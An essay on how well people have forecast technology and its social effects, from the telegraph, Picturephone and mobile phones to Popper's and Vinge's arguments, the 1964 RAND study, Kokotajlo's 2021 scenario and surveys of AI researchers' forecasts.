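People had the same hope for the telephone. In 1891 John J. Carty, later AT&T's chief engineer, predicted telephone calls without wires. He also wrote that a world telephone system would one day join everyone on Earth in "one brotherhood". He was right about wireless calls and the worldwide network, but wars continued.

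Elon University lists many other social effects that Pool found in old predictions. Some people expected the telephone to help the police, and others expected it to help criminals. It helped both, so a forecaster could have been right about either use and still not known whether crime would rise or fall. Pool noticed that the hope of defeating crime by telephone came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or experts on policing.

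Pool's own forecasts were similarly uneven. He died in 1984, before most people had heard of the internet, but *Why Predictions Matter* (Anderson, 2005) credits him with foreseeing that linked computers would form an open communications network and that regulators might try to restrict it. *What Next?* (Etheredge, 1997) describes one of his last writings, in which he also expected the new networks to start changing "unnatural institutions" such as the nation state, large bureaucracies and megacities. The word "changing" makes this forecast hard to score, but the number of cities with more than ten million people rose from 10 in 1990 to 33 in 2018.

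### AT&T's Picturephone

The idea of a telephone with pictures is almost as old as the telephone. In 1878 the journalist Kate Field predicted that people hundreds of miles apart would see each other as they talked. In 1964 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair and opened public booths in three cities. A three-minute call cost between $16 and $27, well over $100 in today's money.

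In 1970 AT&T launched an improved Picturephone for homes and offices, starting in Pittsburgh. It forecast 100,000 subscribers by 1975, one million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 Picturephones. In 1973 AT&T gave up trying to sell the service nationally. The service had about 500 subscribers at its peak, so even the forecast for 1975 was at least 200 times too high.

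The video part of a Picturephone call used about 300 times as much network capacity as the sound, yet produced only a small, blurry black-and-white picture. Like any new network, the service also had few users. A subscriber in Pittsburgh could make video calls to at most 32 other people, and there was no long-distance service.

A. Michael Noll, a former AT&T manager, thought the Picturephone failed because people were satisfied with ordinary telephone calls and did not want to be seen, and that technology and cost had little to do with it. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* includes his account of AT&T's market research. The product cost $500 million to develop, and Noll believed that once senior managers had committed themselves to such a project, researchers would report only the encouraging results. Elton describes a similar pattern in business video conferencing. Companies had already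 committed a lot of money by the time laboratory experiments showed that seeing the other people added less than everyone had assumed, and they mostly ignored the findings.

In 1992 Noll still saw no sign of widespread demand for video calls. When he asked his lecture audiences whether they would like to be seen while using the telephone, hardly anyone raised a hand. Some years later, Invention & Technology called the Picturephone a solution in search of a problem and predicted that video would never come close enough to meeting in person. But in April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Zoom alone counted 300 million participants in its video meetings each day.

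The sceptics were right about the Picturephone but wrong about video calls. Elton had warned against confusing the two, because a class of services fails only if every product in it fails. Cost also seems to have mattered more than Noll thought. Most people who make video calls today use a phone or computer they bought for other reasons, and the call costs them almost nothing extra. Asking people whether they wanted to be seen did not reveal what they would do under those conditions. Elton saw no evidence that surveys of potential users' opinions had any value for predicting demand.

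He had also noticed that much of the value of video conferencing came from meetings that otherwise would not have happened. The people selling it had counted the business trips it could replace but missed these additional meetings. In 2020, most meetings would not have happened without video conferencing.

### The forecast for mobile phones

Around 1980, soon after overestimating demand for the Picturephone, AT&T badly underestimated demand for mobile phones. It asked the consulting firm McKinsey for a forecast, and McKinsey predicted about 900,000 users by 2000. The original report is not public, so the story relies on later accounts, including one in The Economist in 1999. The accounts differ on whether the figure was for the United States or the whole world.

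Even if the forecast covered only the United States, it was far too low. The country had more than a million mobile subscribers by the end of 1987, 25 million by 1995 and about 109 million by the end of 2000, roughly 120 times the forecast.

According to The Economist, the consultants noted that the handsets were very heavy, the batteries kept running out, the coverage was patchy and calls were extremely expensive. All of this was true. The first hand-held mobile phone on sale in the United States, in the early 1980s, weighed about 800 grams, cost nearly $4,000 and allowed about half an hour of conversation. But the consultants were wrong to treat these faults as permanent. Engineers could make batteries and electronics better and cheaper every year, and each new subscriber gave companies more money to build masts.

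Some evidence of demand for mobile phones already existed. Invention & Technology mentions that car phones, which used an older radio system with very few channels, had long waiting lists. People were willing to wait for them even though they were expensive and inconvenient, while nobody had queued for a Picturephone.

We do not know what range of outcomes the consultants thought possible, and one wrong forecast does not prove that they reasoned badly. Etheredge recalls Pool's explanation that if two outcomes each have a 30% chance and a third has a 40% chance, a forecaster should name the third as the most likely and also expect to be wrong. But an error of this size suggests that the consultants should have given a very wide range around 900,000, or warned that the figure depended on how quickly handsets improved.

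### The internet in 1995

In February 1995 Newsweek published a column by Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had used computer networks for about twenty years and was famous for tracking down a hacker. He doubted that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet, and wrote that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper". He said that his local shopping mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month, and that the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople. He had also spent 15 minutes looking online for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar without finding it.

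Most of Stoll's criticism accurately described a poor early product, as did the consultants' complaints about mobile phones. Amazon opened its online bookshop five months later, and within a few years secure payments and better search engines had dealt with two of his main objections. Stoll later called the column a howler. His warnings about anonymous abuse and about computers isolating people have held up better. They were predictions about how people would behave online and did not depend on the technology staying bad.

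Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the office networking standard Ethernet and wrote a column for the trade magazine InfoWorld, made a more precise prediction. In December 1995 he predicted that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova" and collapse during 1996. One reason he gave was that internet companies charged customers a flat fee regardless of use, which would not pay for the capacity that growing traffic required.

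The online service AOL did fail for 19 hours in August 1996, cutting off about six million subscribers, but the internet as a whole kept working. Metcalfe had promised to eat his words if he was wrong, and at a conference in 1997 he blended the column with some liquid and ate it.

Metcalfe had thought about both the technology and the market, as Pool recommended, but he misjudged how investors would respond. They expected the internet to keep growing and paid for so much new cable in the late 1990s that a lot of it lay unused after the stock-market crash of 2000. A forecaster who asks the questions Pool recommended can still answer them wrongly. Metcalfe's prediction was at least easy to check, because he gave a date and described an event that everyone could recognise.

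Most of his contemporaries did not take that risk. Book and Frontani used Pool's approach to study 244 predictions made about the internet from 1993 to 1995, mainly in The New York Times and Wired. They did not grade the predictions because most were too loosely worded to measure.

A few people gave numbers. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT guessed that one billion people would be online by 2000. Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic technology, predicted in 1992 that the internet would have 100 million American users by the end of the decade and tens of millions more abroad. Two years later he raised his forecast to 300 million worldwide. In 2000 the internet had roughly 400 million users, including about 120 million Americans, so Cerf's later forecast was fairly close. Negroponte's figure was two and a half times too high, but the number of users reached a billion around 2005, so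 he was wrong mainly about the timing.

An engineer called Bob Smith made two predictions for 2015 in Wired. He thought living without the internet would be like living without electricity, which was nearly true in rich countries. He also expected violent conflicts between virtual and actual communities to be a permanent part of life, but it is hard to say what would count as such a conflict.

### Sorting the errors

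Forecasts with the wrong date can look like complete failures for years. In 1912 the writer S. C. Gilfillan promised readers "the home theatre of 1930", with moving pictures and sound in every home. Most American homes did not have a television until the mid-1950s. In the late 1970s technical experts expected electronic mail to beat the fax machine easily, because it could send the same text with far less data. Businesses found fax simpler and adopted it first, and in 1991 Elton cited the forecast as an example of experts misreading what customers wanted, but e-mail later overtook fax.

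| Kind of error | Examples | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong use | The telephone as a source of concerts; videotex as something to read | Change of the wrong kind |
| Wrong price or market | The Picturephone | Too much change |
| | Preece on messengers; Metcalfe on investment | Too little change |
| Wrong speed | Gilfillan's home theatre; Negroponte's billion users; e-mail against fax | Too much change too soon |
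| Right device, wrong social effect | The telegraph and telephone as causes of peace; Pool on megacities | Too much change |
| Dismissal because the first version was poor | Mobile phones; Stoll on online shopping | Too little change |

Some of these cases could move to another row. In 1975 the Picturephone looked like a product nobody wanted, but Kate Field's 1878 prediction now looks correct and very early.

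The table cannot show whether predictions err more often towards scepticism or enthusiasm, because it lists famous cases, and some kinds of mistake are more likely to become famous. People with a new product to sell like to tell stories about sceptics who dismissed something that later succeeded. Such stories were popular enough that engineers passed around a memo that Western Union never wrote. Enthusiasts whose products disappeared are easier to forget, although AT&T is remembered because it spent $500 million.

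Today's AI makes mistakes that stop many organisations from relying on it. The mobile-phone forecast is a reason not to assume that these faults will last, but the Picturephone shows that a poor first version can take decades to become a good one. People joined waiting lists for car phones despite the phones' faults, so one test is whether people pay for AI despite its own. They do, and the leading companies' revenue has grown very quickly. That makes AI more like the car phone than the Picturephone, and it is good evidence that people will go on using AI. It is much weaker evidence that AI will make the world unrecognisable, because people also paid to use the telegraph, and Briggs and Maverick were still wrong to predict that it would bring peace.

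## Why is it hard to predict social change from the technology of the day?

Wise found that people predict inventions better than their effects, which suggests that Briggs and Maverick's mistake about the telegraph was more than bad luck. Some philosophers go further and argue that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

### Predicting knowledge that nobody has

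The best-known version of this argument comes from the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper. His book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacks the idea that history follows laws from which people can predict its course. The online magazine Mises Wire sets out his argument in three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational methods, how knowledge will grow.
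3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest quotes Popper's reason for that step: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it.

In *The Black Swan* (2007), the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb imagines a Stone Age forecaster who must predict the wheel or miss nearly everything important. But a forecaster who can describe a wheel already knows how to build one, and so has more or less invented it.

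Popper is right that nobody can state the content of a discovery before making it, but many useful forecasts leave that content out. A doctor in 1900 could expect an eventual cure for pneumonia without knowing anything about penicillin. For decades, engineers predicted roughly how many transistors would fit on a computer chip several years later, before they knew how to make transistors that small. The wheel is an unusual example because a description of it is almost a design, whereas people described flying machines for centuries before anyone could build one.

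Popper's argument works best against predicting ideas that nobody has thought of yet. No forecaster in 1860 could have listed radioactivity among coming discoveries. Superintelligence is different because Good described in 1965 what such a machine would do, even though he could not build it. The argument therefore doesn't rule out predicting superintelligence. It does apply to whatever a superintelligence would discover, and the effects on medicine, war or work would depend heavily on those discoveries.

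### Is it baseless to predict what nobody can build?

In 2026 two researchers at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm disagreed about this. In a video clip, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi called claims that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless". She argued that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to build a machine smarter than us, and that if people knew, they would have built one already. She concluded that there is "no rational basis for concern".

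Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that the argument is too broad. Nothing in it is specific to AI, so it would apply to every technology that does not yet exist. It would also make economists' growth forecasts baseless, because those forecasts assume that people will keep inventing things.

His main example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said in a talk that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Physicists could already split atoms by firing particles at them, but most of the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. The next day the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way round this. If one neutron could make a nucleus release two more, those two could release four, and so on. The eightieth round alone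 would involve about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard did not know which element, if any, would behave like this. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and within months several groups of physicists found that it gave off extra neutrons. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that somebody might build an extremely powerful bomb, though nobody yet knew how. They wrote that such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and would have to come by ship. They were wrong about that, but they were right that the bomb could be built, which mattered most to Roosevelt.

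Häggström points out that, by Hattiangadi's reasoning, Rutherford's dismissal was justified and the letter to Roosevelt had no rational basis. That is a strong objection to ignoring a technology just because nobody has a blueprint. But Häggström picked a case in which the speculation came true. Knowing that a technology is possible in principle doesn't help much in predicting when it will arrive. In 1955 another physicist, Homi Bhabha, predicted that people would learn to control the energy of nuclear fusion within two decades. Physicists already understood how fusion powers the Sun, but twenty years later nobody had managed to control it.

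A weaker version of Hattiangadi's argument is more convincing. Someone who cannot list the remaining steps to superintelligence cannot count them either, so a forecast that it will arrive by 2030 should come with a wide range of dates. This is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure it will arrive by then, and anyone who is sure it won't. The comparison with economic growth has a similar weakness, because growth forecasts average over thousands of inventions and can hold even if any one of them fails, while a forecast of superintelligence depends on a single invention.

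Her demand for an exact list of operations also fits modern AI poorly. Engineers train a language model on huge amounts of text, and the training adjusts billions of numbers inside it. They can build a model that writes working programs without being able to list the operations it uses to write them.

Häggström notes that Hattiangadi's conclusion could mean either that the chance of such an AI by 2030 is insignificant or that people should ignore the possibility whatever the chance is. He thinks ignoring it would leave people to try new technologies and learn from the accidents. That has mostly worked in the past, because when an inventor died in a crash, others could improve the design, but he fears that a badly made superintelligence would leave nobody to do so. To judge whether the chance is insignificant, he recommends technical work such as Eth and Davidson's study of the feedback loop.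 Arguing about that study's estimates is more useful than arguing about whether anyone may make them.

### Vinge's wall

Vinge thought prediction would fail for a different reason, which is that people cannot work out what a much greater mind would think of, just as an animal cannot work out what people will do. He wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but by then their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future.

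Chess offers a partial test. If you could predict every move of a program that plays much better than you, you could play those moves yourself and be as good as the program. So you cannot predict every move of a much better player, though you can predict who will win.

Chess players use a formula for this, based on ratings that they gain by winning and lose by losing. If one player is D points above the other, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

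expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 points raises it to 0.99. The result becomes easier to predict as the gap grows, although the moves become harder to foresee. Vinge observed in 1993 that chess programs could already beat almost all human players, and in 1997 one beat the world champion.

A superintelligence would not necessarily make everything unpredictable. People could expect to lose a contest against it, without knowing how, but only if it wanted to win and better thinking could win the contest. The second condition fails in noughts and crosses, where the best possible player can only draw against a careful adult because the game leaves no room for greater skill. Narayanan and Kapoor think persuasion and election forecasting are somewhat like this, while their critics think they are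 more like chess, where greater skill can still win.

Chess also has a fixed aim. To predict what a superintelligence would do to families, cities or religion, a forecaster would need to know what it or the people in charge of it wanted, which can't be inferred from a measure of its ability. Forecasters can predict more easily from physical limits, since even a superintelligence would need energy and materials and could not send a message faster than light.

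Vinge made predictions about the years before a greater-than-human mind arrived, but said he had "only analogies" for the period after. He expected machines to take over higher and higher-level jobs as the Singularity approached, and lasting unemployment to follow. He also thought no government ban would hold, because each advance in automation would give too large an advantage to whoever made it. That prediction relies on the motives of people and governments, which were familiar to him. Some of his remarks about ordinary computing have held up well, including that people "vastly underestimated" the power and influence of the internet.

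Being unable to predict events past a certain date is also weak evidence that the world will become unrecognisable. Nobody can predict next week's lottery numbers, but the draw will leave the world much as it was. A forecaster who cannot predict what happens after a certain date has no grounds for describing a paradise, a catastrophe or ordinary life after it. To argue that the change will be large, the forecaster needs a separate reason, such as the possible speed-up in research.

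### Inventions that arrive later

Even if Taleb's forecaster had predicted the wheel, he would not have known what effects it would have. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but nobody there seems to have built carts, probably because there were no horses or oxen to pull them. An invention's effects depend on what else people have, and much of that may not exist yet.

A good example is the RAND study that did so badly in Mullins's assessment, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). In it, 82 experts answered questionnaires about science, population, automation, space, war and weapons over the next fifty years. For each development, they estimated the date by which it had an even chance of happening. The report gives the median date and the range covering the middle half of the answers.

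The experts disagreed more about distant events, and the spread of their answers grew roughly in proportion to the distance. If the median date was x years away, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about two thirds of x to five thirds of x. For an event with a median date of 2000, 36 years ahead, that meant 1988 to 2024. This range probably understated the real uncertainty, because it left out half the experts and everything that none of them had thought of. Gordon and Helmer warned that their study "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected".

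In *Asking the wrong questions* (2017), the technology analyst Benedict Evans reviewed the automation forecasts. Some had come true, such as air traffic control by computer and driverless trains, but he noticed that the experts had often got the order wrong. They expected machines to interpret medical symptoms, translate languages and do housework by about 1990, and to score above 150 on a standard IQ test before 2000. They thought it might take until about 2020 to print a newspaper in the home from a signal sent over a wire. Newspapers were online by the late 1990s, and machines did not come close to that IQ score until the 2020s.

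Evans also found no general-purpose computers, internet or mobile phones in the experts' forecasts. He thinks the experts imagined a separate machine for each job. Instead, people built computers that could do any of these jobs with different software, so a home newspaper became easy once homes had computers and a network. He is slightly unfair, since the science panel did expect a central store of data with wide access by about 1980, although a few people would choose its contents, as in a library.

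A forecaster can get several steps right and still get the next one wrong. Evans describes a 1990 report from TeleGeography, which studies the telephone industry. TeleGeography correctly predicted that people would have computers at home, connect them to a network and send data across borders. It inferred that international telephone traffic would grow, and that state telephone companies would need to agree on how to charge each other for it. But the data went over the internet, and telephone calls soon did too.

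### Customs

In 1946 Evans's grandfather, the science-fiction writer Will Jenkins, published a story about a worldwide computer network that starts giving people information it thinks they ought to have. Yet in the 1950s he could not imagine why his daughter wanted to work. Evans finds the same failure of imagination in much of the science fiction of the time, which he calls "1950s society, but with robots". The rocket pilots are all men, and passengers queue to buy paper tickets for interstellar journeys.

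The RAND experts made a similar mistake in their numerical forecasts. The automation panel expected the automation of offices and services to replace a quarter of the workforce by the late 1970s, and a third of the panel thought social upheaval would follow. Gordon and Helmer wrote that automation was likely to reshape industrial societies, "perhaps beyond recognition", and might leave work for only the very ablest people.

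Offices did get computers, but the number of Americans with jobs rose from about 69 million in 1964 to about 99 million in 1979. Many of the new workers were women. About 39% of American women worked or were looking for work in 1964, and about 60% did by the end of the century. The panel considered ten remedies for unemployment, including a shorter working week and earlier retirement, and none concerned women's work.

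The study did mention one of the inventions that contributed to this change. Its science panel expected cheap and simple contraceptives, such as a pill, by about 1970. Gordon and Helmer discussed the pill as a way to slow population growth, and even as a weapon that one country might secretly put in another's water supply. But the experts did not foresee one of its largest effects on how people lived. In 2002 the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found that early access to the pill had helped American women to marry later and to train as doctors and lawyers.

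The experts also underestimated the population in 2000, expecting about 5.1 billion people when there were about 6.1 billion. Extending the past trend would have given a higher figure than theirs. They mostly agreed about when contraceptives would become available but disagreed more about how many people would use them, which Gordon and Helmer judged the least predictable of the main influences on population. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a later defence of such studies, argues that a forecast is useful if it separates genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. By that standard, the population forecast was more useful than its error suggests, because it identified the doubtful assumption.

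Social effects are sometimes easier to foresee. In 1901 H. G. Wells foresaw the modern suburb by reasoning that a city can spread as far as people are willing to travel each day. If travel time stays the same and transport becomes twice as fast, people can live twice as far from the centre, and the city can cover four times the area. His forecast is an exception to the old remark that everyone predicted the horseless carriage and nobody predicted the traffic jam, which is repeated in an essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Essays Part I*, a collection about life in 2035. Wells was right because he relied on a habit that hardly changed. The RAND experts also assumed habits would continue, but women's working lives were about to change a great deal.

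### When people act on a forecast

A forecast about society can also change the thing it describes. In an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that in the 2000s Shane Legg expected AI with human-level general ability in the late 2020s and went on to help found the AI company DeepMind. If Legg turns out to be right, part of the reason will be that he acted on his own forecast. A warning can have the opposite effect. If a forecast of war frightens governments into negotiating, the war may not happen.

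One of Gordon and Helmer's experts objected that this makes such forecasts circular. They answered with a short mathematical argument. Let x be the published probability of an event, and f(x) its probability once people have read the forecast. The forecaster needs a value of x for which f(x) = x.

Suppose that a war has a 30% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and that governments cut that risk by five percentage points for every ten points in a published forecast. Publishing a forecast of x then changes the risk to 30% − x/2. A forecaster who publishes 30% lowers the risk to 15%, so the forecast is double the actual risk. A forecaster who publishes 20% lowers the risk to 20%, so the forecast is correct.

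The method works if people respond gradually, but not always if they react only past a threshold. If a risk stays at 30% when the published forecast is below 20%, because governments ignore it, and falls to 5% when the forecast is 20% or higher, because they act, then no published forecast can be right. In practice, the bigger problem is that the forecaster has to know f, which means predicting how governments will react, and people find that kind of social prediction difficult.

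Warnings are also hard to grade because people may act on them. The RAND panel on war gave a 10% chance of another major war within ten years, and there wasn't one. The estimate may have been reasonable or too high, or fear of such a war may have made governments more careful. AI forecasters who warn of disaster face the same problem, because a warning that helped prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm afterwards.

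### Testing this on a 2021 forecast of 2026

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is an imaginary history of the next five years, written in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kokotajlo began with 2022, then wrote 2023 as if everything in his account of 2022 had happened, and so on. He said the work made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future" and expected events to diverge from his story quickly.

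Much of the story came true:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI models improve their answers by writing notes to themselves, then by working in organised groups | Both happened, and people now call them chains of thought and agents |
| By 2023, AI earns enough to repay the cost of training within about a year | It did |
| By 2026, AI assistants do useful work | They do |
| By 2026, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | Too low |
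| In 2024, new factories ease the shortage of AI chips | The shortage got worse |
| In 2024, political campaigns rely heavily on AI persuasion before Kamala Harris wins the presidency | AI persuasion had much less visible effect, and Donald Trump won |
| By 2026, the internet splits into political territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda | It did not |

The story predicted some events correctly but got their dates wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of Kokotajlo's later co-authors, notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, two years earlier than in the story. AI also learned to play the negotiation game Diplomacy well three years earlier than predicted.

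Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. He rated 19 right, nine partly right or unclear and seven wrong. The share rated fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on the last. After skimming the list, Spicer thought the technical predictions were generally more accurate than those about society, but he did not count them separately. He spent only about an hour on the grading, and changed several grades after talking to Eli Lifland, another of Kokotajlo's later co-authors.

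Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, went through the story claim by claim and also found that most of the hits were technical and most of the misses were political or cultural. Kokotajlo largely agrees. He told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda and was "probably just wrong" about persuasion, though he remained unsure.

Kokotajlo's explanation is that he extended two kinds of trend, and only one continued. In 2021 AI companies were training ever larger models, and they kept doing so. Many technology companies also seemed to lean left and to remove posts accordingly. Kokotajlo expected them to use AI to remove more, and conservatives to build their own internet in response. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, some companies sided with Trump, and others tried to look neutral. A few people's decisions can reverse a political trend within a year or two, but the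 computing trend was harder to reverse because many companies were competing to continue it.

Social predictions are not always harder to get right than technological ones, however. Kokotajlo was wrong about chip factories, but broadly right that AI would not have visibly sped up world economic growth by 2026, that people would make friends with chatbots, and that companies would shape how chatbots talk about their feelings. Those social effects follow fairly directly from millions of people using a chatbot. The split internet he predicted also required churches, parties and governments to act in particular ways, and each extra requirement made the prediction more likely to fail.

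Some of the gap may come from measurement. AI companies publish a good deal about their products and revenue, while people who run propaganda campaigns keep quiet about their results. Kokotajlo thinks the effect of AI propaganda could be close to nothing, or as large as he predicted without anybody having noticed. Poor measurement doesn't explain the failure of his forecast of a divided internet, because such a division would have been easy to see.

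The story is also relevant to Hattiangadi's argument, because Kokotajlo predicted useful AI agents without knowing how people would build them. He thought companies would train language models on games such as Diplomacy. They mostly used mathematics, programming and web research instead, but agents still arrived roughly when he had expected. He could see what AI companies wanted and that they had several ways to try to get it.

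One successful essay is a small sample, and people read it today partly because so much of it came true. The published essay also left out his boldest predictions. In a later comment on it, Kokotajlo said that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over the world, with the Singularity following by about 2029. His accurate predictions about chatbots are some evidence that he understands AI, but the draft also depends on how governments and the public react, which he predicted less well.

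Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but in the scenario China brings its AI laboratories under central control by the middle of 2026, whereas DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo also thinks that politics now has more influence on AI. A conflict over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips, job losses could turn voters against AI companies, and the American and Chinese governments could agree to slow down or decide to race. Forecasters can't predict any of these by extending a trend, and any of them could change the trends in computing and spending that made the technical forecasts so accurate.

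## How well have people forecast AI itself?

For most of AI's history, people who made bold predictions about it expected too much too soon. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay fits a newer pattern, in which AI has passed many tests earlier than most forecasters thought likely. The forecasters who underestimated AI in the 2020s include AI researchers and people with excellent records on other subjects.

### The early optimists

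In 1957 Herbert Simon, an American economist who helped found AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, another would discover and prove an important new theorem, another would compose music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

Chess took forty years, and the theorem took about as long if we count the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved in 1996. By 1965 Simon was predicting that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence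 of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone alive, so they illustrate Wise's finding that expertise helps forecasters little. Things a child can do, such as recognising a cup or folding a shirt, turned out to be much harder to program than logic. It had seemed reasonable to expect machines to manage them soon, because early programs could already prove theorems in logic and solve algebra problems, which most people find difficult.

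### Driverless cars and radiologists

Later forecasters made similar mistakes about particular jobs. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls hearing in 2012 that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017. When he was writing in 2025, the cars were running in about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. Hinton had combined a forecast about what AI could do with a forecast about what hospitals would need, which also depended on radiologists' other work, regulators and insurers.

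Leaders of AI companies made many of the recent wrong forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known forecasts, five of which had come due by September 2026. The site marked one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It marked Hinton's as wrong, along with three about 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce.

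Five forecasts are far too few to calculate a success rate, and the site chose them because they attracted attention. Altman's could also be judged right or wrong, because companies did use AI agents in 2025 and the verdict depends on what counts as joining the workforce. Another of Amodei's predictions is still open. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as expecting AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

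### What AI researchers expected

Executives have products to sell, so surveys of ordinary researchers may be a fairer test. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four large surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. She asked people who had published at leading AI conferences to predict when AI would reach various milestones.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, compared the first two surveys with events up to 2023. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did very well. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year Grace's judges thought it first did. They put six milestones too early and six too late. Only one milestone fell outside their 90% range, because AI still could not beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

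The 2022 survey asked the same questions, and the forecasts were poor. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the median answer and none arrived later. ChatGPT reached five of them three months after the survey ended, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years. The researchers also gave future dates for things AI had already done. They expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker to arrive in 2027, but one had beaten a former champion in 2019.

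Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, whatever year it is. In both surveys, respondents put moderately hard tasks roughly five to ten years away. In 2016 that happened to be correct, but by 2022 such tasks were months away or already done. If he is right, the first survey's accuracy was partly luck.

The answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2016 Grace asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. She asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which is nearly the same thing, and the median was 2138.

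Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. A forecast that can move that far in a year was never very firm, and the new one may not be much firmer.

Researchers' largest errors were about mathematics. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. In December 2024 Grace asked more than a thousand researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

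AI solved one 28 years before that date. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. The News International's *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it together for 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems, followed in November. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that a computer has checked the proof.

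Some sceptics had said this event would change their minds. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many colleagues thought the time to panic would be when AI solved Millennium problems. He complains that people now say they will take notice only after some later achievement. A test is useful only if the person who sets it accepts the result, though Aaronson is recalling conversations, not citing recorded forecasts.

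### The 2022 tournament

Researchers who build AI may have little practice in forecasting, so the Forecasting Research Institute also turned to skilled forecasters. In 2022 it asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Participants worked in teams, explained their reasoning and could revise their answers for several months. They finished in October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

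By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
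| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters did worse than the experts despite their better general record, with a Brier score of 0.82 against 0.58. Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

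However, the same advances in language models improved all of these scores, so a forecaster who underestimated those advances would get all four questions wrong. The table therefore shows something closer to one large surprise than four independent ones.

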